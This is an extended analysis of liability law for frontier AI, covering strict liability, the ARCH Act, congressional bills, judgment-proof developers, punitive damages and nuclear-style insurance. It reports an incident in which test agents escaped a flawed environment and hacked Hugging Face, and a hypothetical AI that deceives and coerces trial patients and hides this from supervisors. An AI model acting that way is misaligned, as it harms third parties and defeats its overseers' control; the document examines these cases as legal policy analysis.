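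An old argument for strict liability is that an activity should stop if it cannot pay for the damage it does. An English judge made this argument about a dangerous machine in *Powell v. Fall* (1880). Ramakrishnan answers that liability has probably driven vaccines off the market or reduced their production, even though their social value is very high. Strict liability would also affect which markets AI developers enter. Chatbots for the public reach many people with mental health problems, so a developer might prefer to sell equally profitable services to businesses.

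Weil (2024) answers in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that governments should pay separately for the kinds of AI development that benefit outsiders, through grants, tax credits and prizes. In the example, a $4 million grant paid on release would be enough to bring out the second model.

But a grant for the whole model would not affect what the developer trains it to do. Suppose an answer about safe doses of a common medicine is worth 50 cents to the person asking, earns the developer one cent and causes five cents of expected harm through misuse. Under strict liability, the developer loses four cents on each answer and receives the grant whether or not the model answers, so it trains the model to refuse. A government would have to pay for each useful answer to change that decision, and Ramakrishnan doubts that any government could run such a scheme. His argument is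 the stronger one on this point.

Weil could still argue that developers and their customers capture most of the benefits. But a customer's gain influences the developer only to the extent that the developer can charge for it. This argument is therefore fairly persuasive for a product that companies pay a lot to use, but weak for a free chatbot or open weights. The objection from uncaptured benefits is less serious for internal tests because nobody outside the company is using the model, although outsiders may benefit from what the company learns.

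The objection seems decisive against strict liability for every harm that AI causes, a position that *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) also criticises. A narrower rule would cover only harm from abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens, and not harm from ordinary ones, such as sending e-mail efficiently.

Ramakrishnan objects that such lines are hard to draw. One model might be able to attack a power grid by itself, another to find flaws in sophisticated code, and another to find flaws only in simple code, and these abilities differ mainly in how much risk they carry. This objection isn't fatal, because courts already have to decide how many explosives are too many to keep near a town. His more serious objection is that once many models can carry out cyberattacks, publishing one more may help defenders more than attackers, and a rule that ignores that benefit could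 discourage its release.

### The three cases under strict liability

Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test and no human criminal intervened, so its claim avoids two of the doctrine's limits. But most of its losses are not physical, and it would have trouble showing that the danger would remain even with reasonable care. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* attributes the attack to poor supervision and a "flawed and exploitable testing environment". That would be a strong argument for negligence, but under *Indiana Harbor Belt* it weighs against strict liability, because a better environment might have contained the agents.

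OpenAI replied to California that every major AI lab faces the same problem. That reply is more useful to Hugging Face here because, if it is true, ordinary care may not be enough to solve the problem. Hugging Face could plead negligence and strict liability as alternatives. If a court decided that such tests are abnormally dangerous, Hugging Face would not need to prove that OpenAI had ignored the warnings in May and June, because OpenAI would be liable even if its precautions had been excellent.

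The Raine family has little to gain from this doctrine and would do better with product liability or negligence. Adam used ChatGPT for his own purposes, so the exclusion for people who seek a benefit from the activity would probably defeat the claim. Chatbots are also in common usage, which weighs against treating them as abnormally dangerous. Even if a court held that developing frontier models is abnormally dangerous because they might help someone carry out a cyberattack or start a pandemic, OpenAI could reply that a suicide after months of conversation is a different kind of harm, as the deaths of the mink were.

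In the open-weight case, the 200 deaths are clearly physical harm, and of the kind people fear from a dangerous model. The obstacle to strict liability is the criminal's role in causing them. The victims would cite the Alaskan explosives case, but the companies in that case were still storing the explosives when the thieves arrived, whereas this developer had given its model away. A court would probably compare the developer to a gun seller. The Alaskan case would be a closer precedent if the criminal had stolen the weights from the developer's servers. Strict liability might therefore fall more heavily on a developer that tried to guard a dangerous model than on one that gave it to everybody.

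If a legislature or court applied strict liability to publishing the weights, the victims would be much better off than under negligence. They would not have to identify a safeguard the developer should have added, or show that the criminal could not have removed it. They would only have to prove that the attack would not have happened if the developer had never published the model. As in negligence, they could still lose on causation if the criminal could have used another company's model.

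## How a frontier-AI liability statute is built

A legislature can impose strict liability for frontier AI by statute, without waiting for courts to decide whether training a model is an abnormally dangerous activity like blasting. It must then decide which companies to cover, how much harm triggers liability and how long a developer stays responsible for a model. The Future of Life Institute's seven-page *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, published in July 2026 as a template for state legislatures, covers all three.

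### What the declaration changes

The Act declares that developing, training and releasing a frontier model is an abnormally dangerous activity. A judge would no longer apply the Restatement (Third)'s two requirements, that the risk remains despite reasonable care and that the activity is not in common usage. The developer is liable for any catastrophic harm its model causes, however much care the developer took.

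The Act also drops several limits of the common-law doctrine. It does not exclude claims by people who were using the model for their own benefit. It does not require the harm to be of the kind that made the activity abnormally dangerous, which is the requirement that defeated the mink farmer's claim. It covers development as well as release, so it applies to internal tests. The developer cannot argue in its defence that the model acted autonomously or contrary to its design.

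*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's own defence of the bill, compares frontier development to blasting and handling toxic chemicals. One reason it gives is that the companies cannot be trusted to take reasonable care. That is an argument for enforcing negligence law, since the traditional case for strict liability concerns danger that remains even when people are careful. Its better reason is that victims can't prove carelessness when only the developer has access to the evidence. But this is equally true for victims of small accidents, whom the Act does not help.

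### Which companies and models it covers

A developer counts as a frontier developer if it has carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations and develops, maintains or controls a frontier model. The bill prints the number of operations in brackets so that each state can choose its own. A frontier model is one that can perform tasks in at least two domains of human thought, such as language and planning, and can cause a catastrophe.

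The bill requires the developer to have done a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, although the institute's summary applies that threshold to the covered model itself. The bill therefore covers a small model from a large developer if the model is dangerous enough, but not an equally dangerous model from a company that has never done a training run that large. The institute's product liability bill would cover that company too, because it requires either a large enough training run or a dangerous enough model.

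The capability condition will seldom matter in court, because a developer whose model has caused 100 deaths can hardly deny that it was capable of causing them. It matters more before any harm occurs, when a developer deciding whether to buy insurance or delay a release may not know whether the Act applies.

### The thresholds, and the ninety-ninth death

A harm is catastrophic if it results in any of the following:

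- the deaths of 100 or more people
- substantial physical injury or illness to 500 or more people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months

The deaths or injuries can come from one event or from everything a single developer's models do over any twelve months. The infrastructure condition has no numerical threshold. It uses the federal definition of critical infrastructure and adds anything whose disruption would have a debilitating effect on the state's security, economy or public health, so lawyers would argue mostly about the word "significant".

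Neither product liability nor the common law of dangerous activities has a threshold like this. Under the common law, for example, a blasting company is strictly liable even if the only damage is one broken window.

Suppose a statute removes the need to prove fault when a model causes an accident that kills at least 100 people, and courts award $10 million per death. If 99 people die, the families must prove negligence or a defect. If they have a 40% chance of succeeding, the developer's expected liability is $396 million. If 100 people die, the families don't have to prove fault, and the developer's liability rises by $604 million to $1 billion.

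The jump distorts the value of precautions. Each precaution in this table saves 20 lives:

| Deaths fall from | Awards for those 20 deaths | Developer's expected saving |
|---|---|---|
| 120 to 100 | $200 million | $200 million |
| 100 to 80 | $200 million | $680 million |
| 80 to 60 | $200 million | $80 million |

A harm threshold gives a developer far too much reason to keep harm just below it and too little reason to reduce harm further. In practice, few developers could aim so precisely, because nobody knows in advance whether a new pathogen would kill 90 people or 9,000. The threshold affects care more by leaving predictably small harms, such as a single fraud by an AI agent, under the old rules.

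The threshold causes more problems after an accident, when the developer can count the deaths. Because deaths are added up over twelve months, the hundredth death changes the liability rule for the families of the first 99 victims. A developer that had linked 90 deaths to its models would have good reason to settle early on confidential terms and not to investigate ten more possible cases. Lawyers for the 90 families would have the opposite incentive, but they would have to look for more cases without the company's records, and the Act does not require developers to report incidents or keep logs.

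Weil (2024), in *The Pros and Cons of California’s Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, suggests a rule with a less sharp cutoff. Strict liability would apply to catastrophes and to smaller harms that indicate a catastrophe was reasonably likely. The 99 families' claims would probably qualify. However, a court would have to decide how likely a catastrophe was, which is harder than counting deaths.

Critics also object to thresholds on moral grounds. Anthropic reportedly gave federal lawmakers a draft bill that would limit when the government may act against a model. According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), critics accused the draft of letting technology companies dictate acceptable body counts, and the figure in dispute was 50 people. This objection is weaker against the ARCH Act, because the 99 families keep every claim they would have had without the Act.

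The families may even gain a claim. The declaration makes frontier development abnormally dangerous "within the meaning of the common law", and another section preserves common-law claims, so the families could argue that ordinary strict liability now covers them, subject to its usual limits. The institute's summary describes the activity as ultra-hazardous only when it causes catastrophic harm, but the declaration doesn't contain that restriction. A legislature adopting the bill should settle the point, because the families' reading would remove much of the cliff.

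### The chain of developers

When several companies contribute to a dangerous model, the Act makes every frontier developer in the "chain of development" jointly and severally liable. Suppose developer A publishes a model, developer B trains it to be better at hacking, and the result causes $2 billion of harm. If B is bankrupt, A must pay for the whole loss, even if a court holds A only 30% responsible.

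If the harmful model was trained on another model's outputs, a process called distillation, the chain includes the other model's developer. That developer could be in the chain even if a rival distilled its model without permission, unless the developer's contribution was too remote to be a proximate cause. This gives developers a reason to prevent distillation, though it seems harsh on one that tried and failed.

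The Act does not make smaller companies liable. If a start-up buys access to a model and carelessly removes its safeguards, the frontier developer is fully liable under the Act for any resulting catastrophe. The victims could still sue the start-up for negligence, and the developer might be able to recover part of the cost from it under the state's general law.

### Five years of liability for open weights

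A developer that publishes a model's weights is strictly liable for catastrophic harm from any use of the model, or of any model derived from it, for five years after release. This departs greatly from the common law of dangerous activities, which rarely applies to distributors, and from product liability, which requires a defect.

The open-weight clause is more lenient than the general rule in two respects. It covers only "reasonably foreseeable" harm, and it expires after five years. The general rule has neither limit, so a developer that keeps control of its model may face wider liability than one that releases its weights publicly. A court could avoid this result by applying the general rule to open models as well, but the five-year limit would then have little effect, and judges usually prefer the more specific clause.

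Whether five years is long enough depends on how quickly the danger fades. If the expected harm in each year is a fraction *r* of the expected harm in the year before, the first five years contain this share of the total:

1 − *r*⁵

A model that finds flaws in today's software becomes less dangerous as people repair the flaws. If the expected harm halves every year, a five-year liability period covers 97% of it. Knowledge of how to make a pathogen stays dangerous for much longer. If the expected harm falls by only a tenth each year, the same period covers 41%, and the developer can ignore the rest.

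### Deployers, contracts and an accidental ban on insurance

The Act exempts deployers, distributors, cloud companies, ordinary users and universities, unless they are affiliates that share management with a frontier developer. Placing all liability for a kind of accident on one party is called channelling. The Act does this only partially, because a hospital that uses a model carelessly can still be liable in negligence. Under the institute's product liability bill, by contrast, a victim can collect from the hospital.

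The exemption fits the Act's purpose, since a hospital can do little to make a frontier model safer. It also departs from the common law, under which everyone who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity can be strictly liable.

Developers might undo the exemption by contract, so the Act voids any clause requiring someone other than a frontier developer to "indemnify, defend, or hold harmless" the developer. Read literally, this provision would also void the developer's liability insurance, because liability insurers promise to pay a company's damages and defend it in court. A court might read in an exception for insurance, since the institute's stated aim is to protect small businesses, but a legislature should write that exception into the statute.

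The Act also overrides contracts that limit liability or force victims into arbitration. Federal law protects many arbitration agreements from state interference, and developers would certainly invoke it if their own users sued.

### What is missing

The ARCH Act does not cap damages or require developers to carry insurance, although, according to its findings, no single victim or deployer could absorb or insure against the harms it covers. It also does not reduce the award against a developer that tested its model thoroughly, though such a developer should cause fewer catastrophes.

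A less obvious omission is that the Act doesn't help victims obtain the evidence they need to prove that a particular company's model caused the harm. The institute's product liability bill is better on this point because it includes a record-keeping duty.

The state attorney general can seek court orders and civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no limit when the harm involves critical infrastructure. A pandemic that killed thousands could therefore bring a smaller penalty than a long power cut, though in both cases the damages would matter far more than the penalty.

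### The three cases under the Act

Hugging Face has no claim under the Act. Nobody died, and its losses were far below $1 billion in property damage. It could argue that hosting so many models makes it critical infrastructure, but such a limited breach is hardly a significant disruption. If the attack had spread to a power grid, the Act would have applied even though OpenAI never released the model.

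To use the Act, Adam Raine's parents would have to show that OpenAI's models caused at least 99 other deaths within the same twelve months. Causation is the hardest part of their own case, and they would have to prove it for those deaths too. If they succeeded, they would not need to prove carelessness or a defect, and Adam's own use of ChatGPT would not bar the claim, though it probably would at common law.

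The Act is meant to protect people like the victims of the open-weight attack. The 200 deaths and $5 billion of damage pass at least one threshold, and the attack comes within months of the model's release. The developer cannot avoid liability by arguing that the criminal removed the safeguards, because the Act covers derived models. The developer could argue that the attack was unforeseeable, but developers' own public warnings would make that difficult. The victims could still lose if the criminal might have used another company's model, since the Act does not address that problem.

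### Earlier state bills

California's SB 1047, in the version that Weil analysed in May 2024, would instead have required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take listed precautions, including a kill switch and a written safety protocol. A developer could have avoided these duties by reasonably concluding that its model lacked hazardous capabilities, such as enabling a cyberattack that caused $500 million of damage. Civil penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of training the model, excluding labour, and 30% for later violations.

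Weil welcomed SB 1047 but objected that developers would pay only if they broke one of its duties. If nobody has thought of a better precaution, no prosecutor can show that the existing ones were inadequate. Weil also thought that penalties should depend on a model's risk rather than its training cost. The ARCH Act largely addresses the first objection. But SB 1047 would have let the state stop a dangerous project before anyone was hurt, whereas a developer breaks no rule in the ARCH Act until a catastrophe happens.

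The legislature passed an amended version, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. He objected that a model's size and cost are a poor guide to its danger, and that small, specialised models might be just as risky. Part of this objection also applies to the ARCH Act. Its criteria include what a model can do, but they still exclude every company that has not carried out a very large training run.

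Rhode Island's S0358 came closer to strict liability. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) explains that the bill would make developers liable for injuries to people who were not using the model, if the AI's behaviour would have been negligent or an intentional tort in a human. Taking care would not be a defence for the developer. The court would presume that the AI had the mental state the tort requires, unless the developer rebutted this. In June 2025 the bill was pending in the state Senate's Judiciary Committee.

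S0358 sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage, so it would fit a break-in like the one at Hugging Face much better than the ARCH Act does. But it would exclude the Raine family, because Adam was a user.

### Two proposals in Congress

In October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, according to Targeted News Service. Members circulate discussion drafts for comment before introducing a bill. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) says the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care.

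Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have proposed a narrower bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that the current law requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told senators that reports of the incident would "read like a criminal indictment" if they had described employees instead of agents.

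Some lawyers think the existing law might be enough. Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and AI lawyer, told Johnson that only the first company to have such an accident could plausibly plead ignorance. But knowing that an agent may someday hack something is different from knowing about a particular break-in. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, would not bring such a charge under the present statute.

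According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), the senators' bill has separate liability tests for operators and developers. An operator is liable if it knows that its agent will recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer is liable if it fails to install reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Both face civil and criminal liability, and Murphy has said executives could go to prison.

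Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes the test for developers as reckless design, which is harder to prove than a failure to install reasonable safeguards. The difference matters a great deal when the penalty is prison. Early reports differ on the bill's status. Roll Call and LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, write that the senators planned to introduce it, while Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, writes that they already had.

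| | ARCH Act | CLAIM Act | Hawley–Murphy bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Strict, for catastrophic harm | Strict, for harm by agents | Fault, for hacking by agents |
| Who brings the case | Victims, individually or as a class; state attorney general | Third parties harmed by agents | Federal and state attorneys general; victims may depend on the existing civil action |
| Defences | For open weights, that the harm was unforeseeable or came after five years | Reasonable care is no defence | For developers, reasonable safeguards, or no reason to know the agent could hack |
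| Status | Model bill for states, July 2026 | Discussion draft, October 2026 | Announced September 2026 |

The Hawley–Murphy bill may be the most useful of the three to a future victim in Hugging Face's position, even though it requires fault. The hacking law already lets victims sue, and it counts the cost of investigating an attack and restoring systems as a loss, so the usual rule against recovering purely economic loss would not bar their claims. OpenAI was testing its model's hacking ability, so it plainly knew that the model could hack, but it would argue that isolating the agents was a reasonable safeguard. The present law also bars victims from suing over the negligent design of software. Unless the senators change that provision too, victims might have to rely on prosecutors.

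Under the CLAIM Act, Hugging Face would not have to argue about safeguards, but whether it recovered its costs would depend on which losses the final text covers. Neither proposal would help the Raine family much, because Adam was a user and his case did not involve hacking.

Ohm would combine parts of both approaches. LaCasse reports that he suggested letting consumers sue developers and deployers under the hacking law. Under his proposal, strict liability would apply when an AI-related attack causes death or serious physical injury, which would help the first victim as much as later ones.

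### Objections, and the sponsors' replies

In AI Frontiers, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier warns that state AI bills depend on vague terms such as "reasonable protections" and "unreasonable risk", which judges without technical training would have to interpret. Companies might respond by producing paperwork instead of making their systems safer. This is a fair criticism of SB 1047 and of the developer's test in the Hawley–Murphy bill. Strict liability largely avoids the problem because the court doesn't have to decide how much care was enough. The ARCH Act also has vague terms, such as "significant disruption", but these concern the size of the harm rather than how engineers should work.

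Frazier also worries that small companies can't afford lawyers to follow dozens of state laws. The Future of Life Institute answers that its bill covers only the few companies that train or control the most powerful models, and exempts start-ups. This is a good answer for now, but a fixed computing threshold will cover more companies as computing gets cheaper.

Variation between states is a more serious problem. The ARCH Act applies whenever anyone can use the model from within the enacting state, even if the catastrophe happens elsewhere. If one state adopted it, victims across the country might try to sue there. This would reduce the patchwork of state laws that Frazier fears, but only by letting one legislature make policy for the other 49 states. Courts might well refuse to apply the Act so broadly.

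Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, wants Congress to prevent such experiments. His *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* proposes a three-year national "learning period" to avoid a patchwork of precautionary rules, and relies on the common law to hold developers accountable. A bipartisan House draft, reported in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". The draft would probably preempt the ARCH Act, because the Act declares that development abnormally dangerous.

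The common law is not uniform, as contradictory rulings on whether software is a product show, and it leaves gaps. Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told Eastland that it is unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm. According to Stanciuc, Weil warned in Bloomberg's report that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that existing law could leave nobody liable. That may be true of an unforeseeable financial loss, but it is too pessimistic about deaths caused by carelessness.

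The sponsors' weakest answer is to the objection that the statute burdens open release. Five years of uncapped liability for other people's crimes would lead many developers to keep their weights private, including some whose models help defenders and researchers more than criminals. Weil accepts this consequence. He argues that a developer should restrict access unless it can be confident that its model would not cause enormous damage in the wrong hands, and that it makes little sense to subsidise American AI to compete with China while giving China the resulting models.

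Weil replies more broadly that a model worth more to society than it costs should still be profitable to build. This does not hold when a developer gives its model away, because the developer then collects almost none of the benefit.

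## When the harm is larger than the developer can pay

The victims of the open-weight attack have claims worth $7 billion. If the developer has $2 billion in assets, they can recover at most 29 cents on the dollar, even under the ARCH Act, which has no cap. The developer also has less reason to take care beforehand, because it pays nothing for harm beyond its assets.

A company that cannot pay for the harm it may cause is judgment-proof. Steven Shavell set out the economics in a 1986 article, *The Judgment Proof Problem*. The total cost to society is spending on care plus expected harm, *x* + *p*(*x*)*H*. If the developer's assets *A* are worth less than the harm *H*, it instead minimises

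*x* + *p*(*x*)*A*

With assets of $5 billion and possible harm of $200 billion, it behaves as if it will pay for 2.5% of the harm.

### Negligence and strict liability when ruin is possible

Ramakrishnan argues that this problem counts against strict liability. Suppose a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model cautiously, with a 1% risk of $1 trillion of damage, or more profitably, with a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the company, so liability gives it no reason to forgo the more profitable release. Under negligence, a company that released the model cautiously might persuade a jury that it took reasonable care, and it would then keep its assets.

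His second example has enough figures to test the argument. A catastrophe would do $200 billion of harm, the developer has $5 billion, and the risk is 2% if it takes no precautions. It can choose among three safety regimes (costs are in millions of dollars):

| Safety regime | Cost | Risk of catastrophe | Total cost to society | Developer's cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 4,000 | 100 |
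| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,010 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,050 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 400 | 205 |

Society does best with the comprehensive regime. Under strict liability the developer picks the basic one, which is cheapest for it. (Money spent on safety is no longer there for victims to collect, which makes safety slightly cheaper for the developer, but with risks this low the effect is negligible.)

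Under negligence, the developer's choice depends on what the court requires. If reasonable care means the advanced regime, the developer complies, because it can spend $50 million and owe nothing, while the basic regime has an expected cost of $60 million. If reasonable care means the comprehensive regime, complying costs $200 million and the basic regime still has an expected cost of $60 million, so the developer does not comply.

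Ramakrishnan writes that negligence gives developers a significant incentive to adopt both of the better regimes, depending on how closely the court's standard of reasonable care tracks the reductions in risk. His figures support this only for the advanced regime. A developer that takes no precautions expects to lose only $100 million, however closely the standard tracks the risk, so it will not spend $200 million on the other regime to avoid liability.

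The advanced regime halves the risk, so if the developer omits it and harm follows, the probability that the omission caused the harm is again exactly 50%. The ordinary rule requires more than 50%, so the claimant loses and the developer can stay with the basic regime for $10 million. Negligence does better than strict liability here only if the court relaxes that rule, as in *Zuchowicz*.

Richer developers have more to lose and behave better. Under strict liability, the comprehensive regime becomes cheaper than the advanced one when

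200 + 0.001*A* < 50 + 0.005*A*

with *A* in millions, which means assets above $37.5 billion. If negligence law requires the comprehensive regime, the developer complies when 200 < 50 + 0.005*A*, which means assets above $30 billion. The same method gives the other thresholds in this table, which assumes that claimants can prove causation. The thresholds follow from Ramakrishnan's figures but don't appear in his article.

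| Developer's assets | Strict liability | Negligence, if courts require the advanced regime | Negligence, if courts require the comprehensive regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1–4 billion | Basic | Basic | Basic |
| $4–8 billion | Basic | Advanced | Basic |
| $8–30 billion | Advanced | Advanced | Advanced |
| $30–37.5 billion | Advanced | Advanced | Comprehensive |
| Above $37.5 billion | Comprehensive | Advanced | Comprehensive |

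Negligence works better than strict liability only for developers in a middle range of wealth, and where that range falls depends on the standard of care that courts set. Poorer developers behave the same way under either rule. For the richest developers, strict liability works at least as well as negligence, and it works better if courts require too little care.

Ramakrishnan also argues that under strict liability, a company's lawyers and compliance staff would lose influence to businesspeople and programmers who may be less sensitive to risk. Under negligence, he reasons, the general counsel can tell the company's leaders that better testing offers some protection from ruin. But under strict liability, a lawyer could still point out that better testing makes the catastrophe less likely, and that the company will lose everything if it happens.

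### Which developers are judgment-proof?

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Cristian Trout, 2025) considers whether the main developers could pay $20 billion. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, because each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Smaller start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere would probably go bankrupt. OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to judge, because most of their assets were people and ideas, which creditors can't easily sell, but investors might have supplied more money. These figures date from mid-2025, and fast-growing start-ups may now be able to pay more.

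Larger harms would exceed what any company could pay. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites an estimate that the COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and an engineered virus could be worse. A wealthier developer will therefore take more care to prevent mid-sized disasters but will still mostly disregard the largest ones.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes making developers pay for catastrophes before they happen, because the damages afterwards would be too large to collect. When a model causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests the outcome could easily have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe the developer risked.

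In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug can't recruit enough people honestly. It deceives and coerces patients into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each patient receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of compensation.

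Weil gives a general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. The punitive award to one claimant is

*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ / *C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ / *E*ₐ)

*N* is the expected harm that would be too large to compensate, given what the developer knew or should have known when it trained or deployed the model. *C*ₚ is the claimant's compensatory damages, and *C*ₜ is the total expected harm that courts can compensate.

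The last fraction measures how closely the claimant's injury is related to the catastrophe. If precautions that halve the risk of the injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, *E*ₚ is 1. If they reduce the risk of catastrophe by only a tenth, it is 0.2. *E*ₐ is the average across all compensable harms. A filter for conversations about suicide would do little to prevent a pandemic, so the Raine family could expect almost nothing under this formula. Isolating test agents properly would help prevent much larger attacks, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face could lead to a large award.

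The size of the punitive damages depends on whether *C*ₜ means the harm that occurred or the harm that was expected, and Weil's post describes it both ways. Suppose the clinical trial had only a 10% chance of going wrong in this visible way. If the jury divides by the $10 million of harm that occurred, the punitive damages total $2 billion, but beforehand the developer expects to pay only a tenth of that. If the jury divides by the expected harm of $1 million, the total is $20 billion and the developer expects to pay $2 billion, which gives it the incentive Weil wants. But many developers could not pay $20 billion, so the judgment-proof problem returns.

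Under the proposal, Ramakrishnan's developer with $5 billion would find the comprehensive safety regime cheapest only if the chance of a near miss is about 7% or higher. This assumes that the chance is the same under every regime and that courts scale the award correctly, though the developer can never pay more than it has. Weil accepts that the proposal fails if near misses are unlikely, or if the cheapest ways to prevent small accidents do nothing about large ones.

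Juries would also have to estimate *N*. Weil suggests that evaluators list ways a model might cause a catastrophe. For each, they would estimate the chance that the model is capable of it and the chance that it would do it if it could. Adding up the expected harm from each gives a minimum estimate, because the list will miss some possibilities.

In the 2024 AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil says that errors in jury awards matter little if they aren't biased in one direction, because developers respond to the average award they expect. This holds for a company that can pay every award. If the highest awards would bankrupt the company, the errors no longer cancel out, and it expects to pay too little.

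The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a formula that would leave juries less discretion. Punitive damages would rise with the number of items the accident matched on a checklist of ways AI might kill everyone. Weil objects that many of the items are matters of degree and that they don't all deserve equal weight. A fixed formula would be more predictable, though, and Weil would support one in legislation if it were good enough.

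The legal obstacles are serious. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, which few victims of an AI accident could prove. The Constitution's guarantee of due process also limits their size. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards much above nine times the compensatory damages would be constitutional, and the award in Weil's example is 200 times the compensatory damages. *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993) gives him some support. The court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm, but that defendant had acted in bad faith. A legislature could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, but not the constitutional limit.

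Hugging Face would have a better argument for recklessness than most victims would, because OpenAI's staff let the evaluation continue after the June alert. But it would first need to win ordinary damages, which is doubtful because most of its losses are economic.

### The nuclear bargain

Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s. An accident could have bankrupted a plant's owner, and insurers would not cover the risk. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited the industry's liability and required it to buy insurance.

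Under the US Price-Anderson Act, the owner of a large nuclear plant has had to carry $500 million of private liability insurance for each site since January 2024. If an accident costs more, every owner in the country contributes up to about $166 million per reactor, paid in annual instalments. The country has about 95 reactors, so the two layers together provide roughly $16 billion. As *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains, the Act caps liability at the maximum insurance available to the industry. Congress has committed to consider further compensation if that runs out.

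The Act also channels the cost of an accident to the plant's operator. Victims may sue the supplier of a faulty valve, but the operator's insurance pays. After a serious accident, the operator can't defend itself by proving it was careful.

Europe has a smaller version under the Paris Convention, an international treaty on nuclear liability. According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), the convention provides at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the state and €300 million from the member states together.

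Compulsory insurance affects care because the company has to pay for the risk in advance. If Ramakrishnan's developer had to buy $16 billion of cover and the insurer priced the risk exactly, the developer's total cost would be $170 million with the basic regime, $130 million with the advanced one and $216 million with the comprehensive one, so it would choose the advanced regime. That is a better result than strict liability produces without insurance, and victims don't have to prove carelessness. The comprehensive regime would be cheapest only if the developer had to buy at least $37.5 billion of cover, but Trout estimates that the largest companies can buy no more than about $20 billion.

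Capping liability at the amount of cover insurers will sell makes poor developers more careful but rich ones less careful. A developer with $300 billion of assets would choose the comprehensive regime under ordinary strict liability, because it could lose the full $200 billion. If the law capped its liability at $16 billion, it would switch to the advanced regime.

Weil, who would require insurance but not cap liability, rejects the Price-Anderson model for another reason. Regulators knew how to make nuclear plants safe, so society could reasonably relieve their owners of the largest losses. Nobody knows what rules would make a very capable AI system safe, so Weil wants developers to bear those losses or insure against them. He thinks the Price-Anderson model makes sense only if the purpose of liability is compensation.

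### A cap that developers could not otherwise pay

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) adapts the nuclear bargain to AI. A developer would have strict, limited and exclusive liability for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. A statute might define these by the size of the loss, the type of technical failure, the weapon involved or the infrastructure affected.

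Trout would set the cap well above what the developer could otherwise pay, which answers the worry about rich companies. He mentions $200 billion, beyond which more liability would probably make developers do less rather than take more care. He also argues that premiums would be prohibitive without a cap, and that AI's benefits to outsiders justify keeping premiums affordable. Under a $200 billion cap, the developer would be liable for all the harm in Ramakrishnan's example.

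Exclusive liability means that victims could sue the developer but not the hospital or bank that used the model. One argument for this is that the developer can usually prevent a catastrophe more cheaply than those users can. Exclusivity also makes the insurance easier to supply, because insurers don't have to cover several companies for the same accident. But a bank that carelessly gave an agent control of its payment systems would owe nothing under this rule if the agent caused a catastrophe.

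The definition would be harder to apply to AI than to nuclear power. A reactor accident happens at a known site and releases measurable radiation. An AI catastrophe might involve several companies' models and build up over months, and lawyers could argue at length about whether a limited break-in "easily could have" become a catastrophe. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts similar disputes over what counts as an insurable AI incident.

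A larger difficulty is that insurers might cover only $20 billion of a $200 billion cap. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government cover risks too large for insurers and charge developers a fee based on their risk. If the government covered the remaining $180 billion, an accurate fee would be $1.8 billion under the basic regime and $180 million under the comprehensive one. That difference would give the developer a strong reason to choose the comprehensive regime.

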